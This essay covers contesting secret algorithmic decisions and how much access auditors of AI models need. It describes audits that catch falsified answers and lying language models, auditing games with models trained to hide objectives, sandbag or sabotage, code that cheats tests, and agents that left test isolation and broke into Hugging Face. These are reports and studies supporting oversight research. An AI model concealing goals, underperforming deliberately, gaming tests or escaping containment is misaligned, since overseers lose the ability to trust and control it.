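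Each score depended on other teachers' results, so a teacher who wanted to verify her own score would have needed the data behind all of them. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which could change everyone else's reports.

The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test. Their samples no longer existed and could not be retested, so an appeals court overturned the dismissals. He applied the same principle to the teachers, reasoning that a public agency may not make such serious decisions with secret algorithms whose results people cannot check. He concluded that the remedy is to drop the policy and let the company keep its secrets.

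This ruling only let the teachers' claim go to trial, but the district settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

The constitutional rule does not bind a private lender, but the practical problem could still arise if the lender's model scored applicants against one another. An expert who received only part of the code might then be little better able than the applicant to tell whether her score is right.

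### Advocates who can't consult their clients

Under a 2005 British law, the government could impose a control order, a set of severe restrictions, on someone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. A judge reviewing the order could hear intelligence that neither the suspect nor his own lawyers were allowed to see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represented the suspect's interests in those closed hearings. The advocate had full access to the secret evidence and was best placed to test it, but could not discuss it with the suspect.

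Sir Anthony Clarke, a senior judge, described the job of special advocates in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). They can press for more documents, ask for summaries the suspect may read, and test the evidence. They take the suspect's instructions before they see the secret material. Afterwards they need the court's permission to communicate with him, since even a question could reveal what the government knows.

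Suppose the secret evidence against a suspect is that he met a known terrorist on 3 May, when he was in hospital. His advocate can question the informant's reliability but has no reason to ask for hospital records. The suspect would have mentioned them at once if he had known the date.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was at first divided over whether this was fair. Lord Hoffmann thought the special advocate provided enough protection in every case. Lord Bingham objected that one suspect had faced "a bare, unsubstantiated assertion which he could do no more than deny". The European Court of Human Rights then decided the question in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), and nine judges of the House of Lords followed it in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). According to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*, a suspect must get enough information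 about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions, and if he does, a trial can be fair even though some evidence stays secret.

A government that refuses to disclose enough can lose the right to rely on the evidence. Baroness Hale, another of the judges, had observed that authorities elsewhere in the world find they can disclose more than they first thought when they are pushed. Companies might well find the same, but somebody has to push them in each case. In October 2009 the High Court held a two-day hearing in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS* on whether one suspect needed to know more.

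These rulings concern serious restrictions on liberty, so they don't give someone refused a loan the same legal right. Their reasoning still helps in judging when a proxy's challenge can replace a person's own.

### The least the person has to know

Some mistakes come to light only if somebody compares what the decision-maker believed with what the person knows to be true. Let *x* be the true facts about the loan applicant, *x′* the facts in the lender's records, and *f* the model. The lender's decision was based on *f*(*x′*), and the applicant wants one based on *f*(*x*). She knows *x*, while an expert with access to the system knows *x′* and *f*. If she tells the expert about her repayment, or the expert shows her the record of the debt, one of them can spot the mistake. The expert can then calculate *f*(*x*). She never needs to see *f*, the part the lender wants to protect.

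The cases suggest two conditions for expert review to substitute for a person's own challenge. The person must know which facts about her the decision relied on, in enough detail to tell the expert which are wrong. The expert must then be able to redo the calculation with the correct facts. Control order cases could fail the first condition, because a special advocate saw all the evidence but could not learn the suspect's answer to it. The Houston teachers' case failed the second, because their expert could not redo the calculation. The court in Vienna came closer to meeting both when it asked for the woman's own data, the formula, and other scores for checking the formula.

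An expert could meet the first condition by questioning the applicant instead of showing her the file. In a terrorism case, the question itself might reveal an informant, but a competitor would learn nothing about a lender's formula from "Have you repaid this debt?" The lender's secret is its model, so the lender has much less reason than a government to withhold the facts about an applicant.

An expert can find a fault that affects everyone in the same way, such as the Alcotest's overflow error, even if the person knows nothing.

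| What went wrong | What the applicant must know | What the expert must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Her file lists a debt she repaid | That the lender counted the debt | Rerun her application without it |
| Her file contains a stranger's debts | Which debts the lender counted | Rerun it with only her own |
| The software miscalculates income for everyone paid weekly | Nothing | Test or inspect the software |
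| Her score depends on errors in other people's files | Nothing, because she can't check their files | Correct those files and recalculate every affected score |

### A model with no short description

The Vienna expert's list was practical because a traditional credit score adds up a limited number of factors, so someone could check it with a calculator. The lender's model might combine 300 figures whose effects depend on one another, and no short description would let anyone reproduce its result. Sending the applicant the whole model would be useless to her, and under the Court of Justice's ruling it wouldn't count as an explanation.

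The first condition is still easy to meet because it concerns the facts rather than the model. An applicant could read a list of 300 facts in an evening and notice a debt she had repaid. The lender can also work out the debt's effect without understanding the model, by running it with and without the debt.

The difficulty is deciding who chooses which facts to change. There are 300 ways to change one fact and 44,850 ways to change a pair (300 × 299 / 2). The lender might truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €400 more a month, but not that removing the repaid debt would also have been enough. The applicant or her expert should therefore be able to choose which facts to test. An expert with access could test all 300 single changes automatically.

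A decision is harder to challenge when the inputs are not a list of facts. Suppose the lender switches to a language model that estimates the risk of default from a year of bank statements. The applicant sends money to her brother every month to help with his rent, and the model treats the payments as instalments on a private loan. She finds nothing to correct, because every line in the statements is accurate and the mistake that counted against her does not appear in any record. Like the suspect in Lord Bingham's example, she could only deny that she was a bad risk.

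The lender could prompt the model to explain its decision, but the explanation may not match what determined the result. An expert would do better to experiment. If the bank statements contained 40 kinds of regular payment, the expert could remove one kind at a time, run the model 40 times, and ask the applicant about any payments whose removal sharply reduced the estimated risk. The expert only knows what to ask after seeing how the system behaves, so they would need to talk to the applicant at that point, which special advocates are normally not allowed to do.

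The experiment might also show that no single kind of payment made much difference and that the refusal came from dozens of small signs. The applicant would then have nothing specific to correct, and the remaining question would be whether the model predicts well. New Jersey could answer a similar question because a laboratory can mix a solution with a known amount of alcohol, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

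The Houston judge's remedy would fit this situation. The lender could keep its model secret but would have to stop using it to refuse people unless it could give them reasons they could contest. The EU's Court of Justice has said that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining a decision. It did not say whether a company that truly can't explain a decision must decide the application again by other means.

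## How much of a model an auditor needs to see

In New Jersey, technicians first tested the Alcotest by giving it samples and comparing its readings. Independent firms read its source code only later. In Houston, the teachers' expert saw more of the code than any teacher would and still could not reproduce a score. Companies resist each increase in access because it exposes more of their secrets, so an auditor has to know how much her question requires.

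### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but she can't see how the model produces them. She could submit invented applications to the lender's model and record which ones it approves. With slightly more access, she would also see the probabilities behind the outputs, such as each applicant's predicted chance of default, so she could tell whether an applicant missed the 8% limit by a little or a lot.

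A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on her own computers, read every activation, and fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

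*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into the kinds below. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Compare approval rates; rerun an application without the repaid debt |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as output probabilities or certain activations | See how close each refusal was to the limit |
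| White-box | Weights, all activations, and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate which small changes to an application would alter the result most |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Trace out-of-date debts to the supplier's file |

Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level of it, because an auditor could receive all the training data without ever running the model.

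Casper and colleagues argued that outside auditors of the most capable AI models, who at the time mostly had black-box access, needed more. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. A model may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the fault.

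Companies have argued that auditors can do without full access. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's own machines without being able to copy the model's weights.

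In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. They note that it works for any type of model, lets the auditor test situations that have not yet come up, and shows how the system would behave in practice. That last advantage depends on the company returning the model's real answers.

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each level indicates how far a result depends on the company's word. At higher levels, auditors see more of the model's internals, training process and governance records, interview staff, and take less on trust. At the top level, they could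 rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best of current practice and say the top two are not yet feasible.

### Measuring what access is worth

Until recently, this debate rested mostly on argument. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments that varied the auditor's access, the number of queries she can make, and her computing power.

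A neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor. It received what an auditor with a given level of access would see and produced an answer, such as an estimate of the gap between two groups. The researchers trained the probe on cases where they knew the correct answer, then scored it on cases it had not seen. They ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times, with different random starting points and data each time.

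They then drew contour lines through the combinations that scored equally well. If one line connects "much access, few queries" with "little access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. A company that refuses to show its model's internals could offer more queries instead.

The researchers applied the method to three tasks. In two of them, the audited models were classifiers that sorted inputs into two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse".

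| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Does the reported answer belong to this query or to another one? | Is the language model lying in this reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 replies for each model |
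| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

### Fairness gaps

For a model *f* and groups A and B, the fairness gap is the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, |E[*f*(*x*) | A] − E[*f*(*x*) | B]|. If a lender approves 70% of one group and 60% of the other, the gap is 0.10.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far, on average, the probe's estimate was from the true gap. A larger probe cut this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. Seeing more of the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

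The gap is a difference between average outputs, so to measure it the auditor mainly needs enough outputs. If she tests 50 people from each group at the lender, the standard error of the gap is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.095, so her estimate of a ten-point gap could be off by 19 points in either direction. With 5,000 people from each group, her estimate would usually be within two points, a precision she would not get from reading the weights.

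### Falsified answers

An auditor can also receive an answer to a query she did not send. Suppose she asks the lender to rerun an application without the repaid debt, and the model approves it. To hide the mistake, the lender sends her the refusal the model produced for a similar applicant.

Goyal and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's answer with its answer to a nearby input that it classified differently. They chose inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the original, so the false answers looked plausible. The probe received the original query and the reported answer and predicted whether they matched.

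They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. "Refused" is a possible answer to almost any application, so the probe would have had to learn the whole model to detect a wrong answer. Averaged over the query and probe budgets, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer may help because it is closest to the input and still contains some information about the application that the model actually processed.

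Those gains bring the average to about 0.69. The probe would rank an honest answer as more suspicious than a falsified one about three times in ten, so its results alone aren't enough to accuse a lender of cheating. An auditor would do better to run the model herself.

The lender could still give the auditor a different model from the one it uses. She could check by running the model on past applications whose results she already knows, preferably from decision letters that applicants kept, since the lender can't alter those. If a substitute agreed with the real model on 98% of applications, its chance of matching all of 500 past decisions would be 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. She would need the version of the model in use when those decisions were made.

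### Lies by language models

The third task used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers took existing conversations in which someone asks the model whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell it to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the hidden instructions.

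Access to the model mattered most here, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. Adding that layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 replies, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 3,000 replies, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 replies did slightly better than one with 30 times as many replies and no hidden layers, though the difference varied between models. With the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, extra replies could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Gemma might therefore give auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

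The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something when a user said he planned to cause harm, models that deliberately chose a different answer under similar pressure, and models that made false claims about themselves. With all the access and data available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. For models that chose a different answer, the AUROC was about chance (0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model).

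Probes with access to hidden layers generally became slightly less accurate on new kinds of lies as the number of training replies grew, perhaps because they learned details specific to the old kind. Similarly, a detector that an auditor trained on the lender's past false statements might fail on the next one if it were of a different kind.

### From these experiments to a real audit

The classifiers in these experiments had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and the researchers generated the data. A lender's model with 300 inputs could behave differently. The language models were real but far less capable than current frontier models, and the lies came from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues say their results may not apply to other audit tasks.

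To detect falsified answers, the researchers trained the probes on about 1,050 models for which they had both honest and falsified answers. Real auditors usually lack such examples. A regulator might create them by training models similar to the lender's, though she could not be sure how similar they were.

Other audit methods might achieve more with the same access, so a low score doesn't prove a task is impossible. The study's main lesson is probably that the right level of access depends on the question. If a law always required access to the weights, it could cause a dispute over secrets without improving a comparison of approval rates. But auditors couldn't detect falsified outputs if the law guaranteed them only outputs.

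### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditors sometimes have to find a fault without knowing what they are looking for. Researchers can test how well they do this by planting a fault in a model and asking another group to find it. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one such test, which they called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

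Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations or chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit such biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told about this training investigated the model.

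Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model inputs and receive its outputs through an API did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The training data were also unusually revealing, because they included documents describing the biases the teams had to discover.

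Later that year, Anthropic researchers gave the same challenge to AI agents, as they report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised that to 42%. Searching the training data and using tools to interpret activations were key to solving it. The researchers had used this challenge to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

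Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama so that others could study it. Prompting the original model to write about an AI assistant in the third person revealed its biases in 11.4% of samples. This method almost never worked on the rebuilt model after the researchers trained it to resist questioning, but one pattern in the activations appeared whenever the model exploited a bias. The researchers did not run a new game with human teams, so nobody knows whether auditors would have noticed the pattern and understood it.

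### Later games

Other groups have changed the planted fault or the auditors' tools, with uneven results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models and asked which ones deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and analysing activations, the team classified one model correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, which is no better than random guessing. The opposing team had designed the models to mislead auditors, so this was a hard test.

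Access to internals and fine-tuning therefore didn't guarantee success. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an easier game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, planting sabotage in three of five models without training them to hide it. One researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught one of the three saboteurs.

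Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison possible in *AuditBench* by producing 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and then named ten suspected behaviours. The agent succeeded if any of the ten was right.

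An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised the average on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. But on the models with the strongest training against confession, agents with white-box tools did almost four points worse than agents without them.

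Sheshadri and colleagues traced part of this to how the agents used the evidence. One hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. A white-box tool correctly pointed to programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Other agents wasted time on false leads from the tools. An expert given a company's activations could have the same trouble if she lacks time to learn what they mean.

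Later studies have had similar results. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how editing a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. When a loan is refused, an expert with black-box access can change the application and rerun it, so she doesn't need to predict the effect.

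An auditor who reads a model's text also depends on what the model writes. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for a clinical setting. Agents with black-box access were much more likely to find a bias when the model expressed it often (the correlation was 0.79). A lender's model that outputs only a number would give these agents no text to examine.

Being able to retrain a model may be more useful to an auditor than being able to read its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, and it worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers chose those seven from 13 because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour when it was triggered. We don't know how the method would do on the other six, or on a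 fault that nobody planted.

### What EU regulators can demand

In May 2026 the European Commission still depended on AI companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI had volunteered a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, order their providers to hand over documents and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

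Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, or to judge compliance when the documents it requested are not enough. It may appoint independent experts to do this, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article does not name weights or activations, so a company could dispute whether it has to provide them. With only API access, the Office could measure a fairness gap well but would struggle to tell whether the company had falsified the answers.

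The Office began with formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August. Some went to developers of advanced models and concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct an Article 92 evaluation.

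In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. It has been preparing for such evaluations by asking experts how to evaluate models from inside a company (European Commission, *Call for participants*) and by holding a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators need.

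A national market surveillance authority would normally oversee the lender's own model. Article 74 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, gives these authorities full access to the documents and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. They can see the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Since the requirements for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, an authority probably has no reason to demand a lender's code before then.

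Even after that date, the source code might be less useful than the training data. A machine-learning system's code mostly shows how the developers built and trained the model, while the weights contain what it learned about borrowers. The training data could at least lead an investigator to the supplier of the out-of-date debt records.

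## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Outside experts began working inside frontier AI companies by invitation in 2026, apparently before the AI Office had sent any in. These embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months and have much the same access as a company's own staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the arrangement in a September essay that called for slower AI development. The essay followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

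### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

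Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact narrowly defined categories of information from METR's public reports. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

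Anthropic seems to have moved towards METR's position during the talks. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms.

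OpenAI named four evaluators in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
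- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. It will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible.

California and Illinois have also begun to write outside review into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As enacted, it does not require them to hire an auditor. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five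 years.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Anthropic | Anthropic, in narrow categories | METR, without approval |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anthropic, which can also refuse permission to publish | SecureBio, with approval |
| OpenAI's four agreements | OpenAI | ITPro gives no rule | Goodfire, and probably the others |
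| California's 2025 law | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, giving reasons | The developer |

The companies have said less about their financial ties to evaluators. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments from anyone, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to bill for model use. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent, for instance by not holding its shares or receiving funding. ITPro's report on OpenAI does not mention fees.

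### Six days with the Hugging Face records

METR had already investigated a serious incident under much tighter restrictions. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three METR researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions about what the agents had done, and they could not query the main model involved.

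METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

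To read all 70,000 messages in six days, each of the three researchers would have needed to get through about 3,900 a day, or one every seven seconds in an eight-hour day. They must have relied on samples or on software to find the important messages, so they could easily have missed something unusual.

An investigator can count messages from the records alone, but the conclusion about motive is harder to check without the model. If the agents attacked to find out how the scoring worked, they should attack less often when they are told. An investigator with the model could repeat the test 100 times with the scoring rules hidden and 100 times with the rules in the instructions. Attacks in 60 runs of the first kind and 10 of the second would support METR's explanation, while 60 and 58 would count against it. METR could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but such accounts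 can be as unreliable as the explanations a lender's model gives for refusing a loan.

An agreed list of questions makes a six-day inquiry possible, but it also gives the company some influence over what the investigators don't look into. In late July, METR had published a general outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need. A list written before an incident is harder for a company to influence than one it negotiates while trying to limit the damage.

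### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's chatbot Claude helps develop its successors, and if each version makes the next one arrive sooner, the company has less time to check each one for dangers. METR's study began before the embedded arrangement and ran under different terms.

METR received test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and documents. It conducted about 15 interviews with important staff on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, according to the METR passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

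The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test results into one score for each model. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that share is.

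Staff reported a far larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

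METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

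In the dispute that followed, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and has now risen by 19, with five of those points coming from the jump. The underlying rate would then be 14 points, or 1.4 times the old one, which is Ord's figure. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez describes both arguments in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* and notes that, according to METR, the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously.

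Ord could test the published scores and propose a better reading of them, but he couldn't respond to evidence that METR had no way to show him. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. However, the public data leave out the internal models, which matter a great deal here. Anthropic's last published estimate was 1.7, and METR's figure was higher partly because it included Anthropic's unreleased models.

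### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

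The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The formal verdict in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, as Anthropic had concluded. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

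METR and Anthropic were looking at nearly the same number, but they disagreed about how to treat an estimate that straddles a threshold. A cautious company would act once it was reasonably likely to have crossed the threshold, because precautions take time and a company that waits for clear proof will usually act late. METR could say which approach it preferred, but the decision belonged to Anthropic, which had also written the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document under review, contains an updated version of that threshold.

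According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had now crossed the line, judging by the current pace and what it expects from its next models. If so, METR's reading was confirmed within months. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

METR (2026) had earlier criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the company's evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It published its original review alongside an updated one and advised people to read the original. This is decent evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends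 on for access.

### The case for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He admitted that the company had "redacted a lot", which makes it harder for others to check METR's work, but said that explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give competitors a roadmap. Faster competitors would worsen the risks that worry METR.

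The safety argument has some force, because if a report explained which uses of AI had doubled the pace of research, rival laboratories would copy them within weeks. But the same information is commercially valuable to Anthropic, which was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Readers can't tell whether a passage was removed for safety or for commercial advantage.

Someone bound to secrecy could judge that without publishing anything, as a data protection authority does when a credit agency claims trade secrecy. In the case of Anthropic's report, thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A second team of evaluators could also read all 100 pages and report only whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

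How much a company removes from a published report depends less on its formal rights than one might expect. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), under an earlier arrangement, METR read an unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions to the public version. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except for removals noted in the report. Anthropic had the broadest right over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it could have vetoed entirely.

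| METR report | What Anthropic could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Veto publication and redact any part | Nothing |
| Review of the automated R&D section, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Some material, which METR describes where it mattered |
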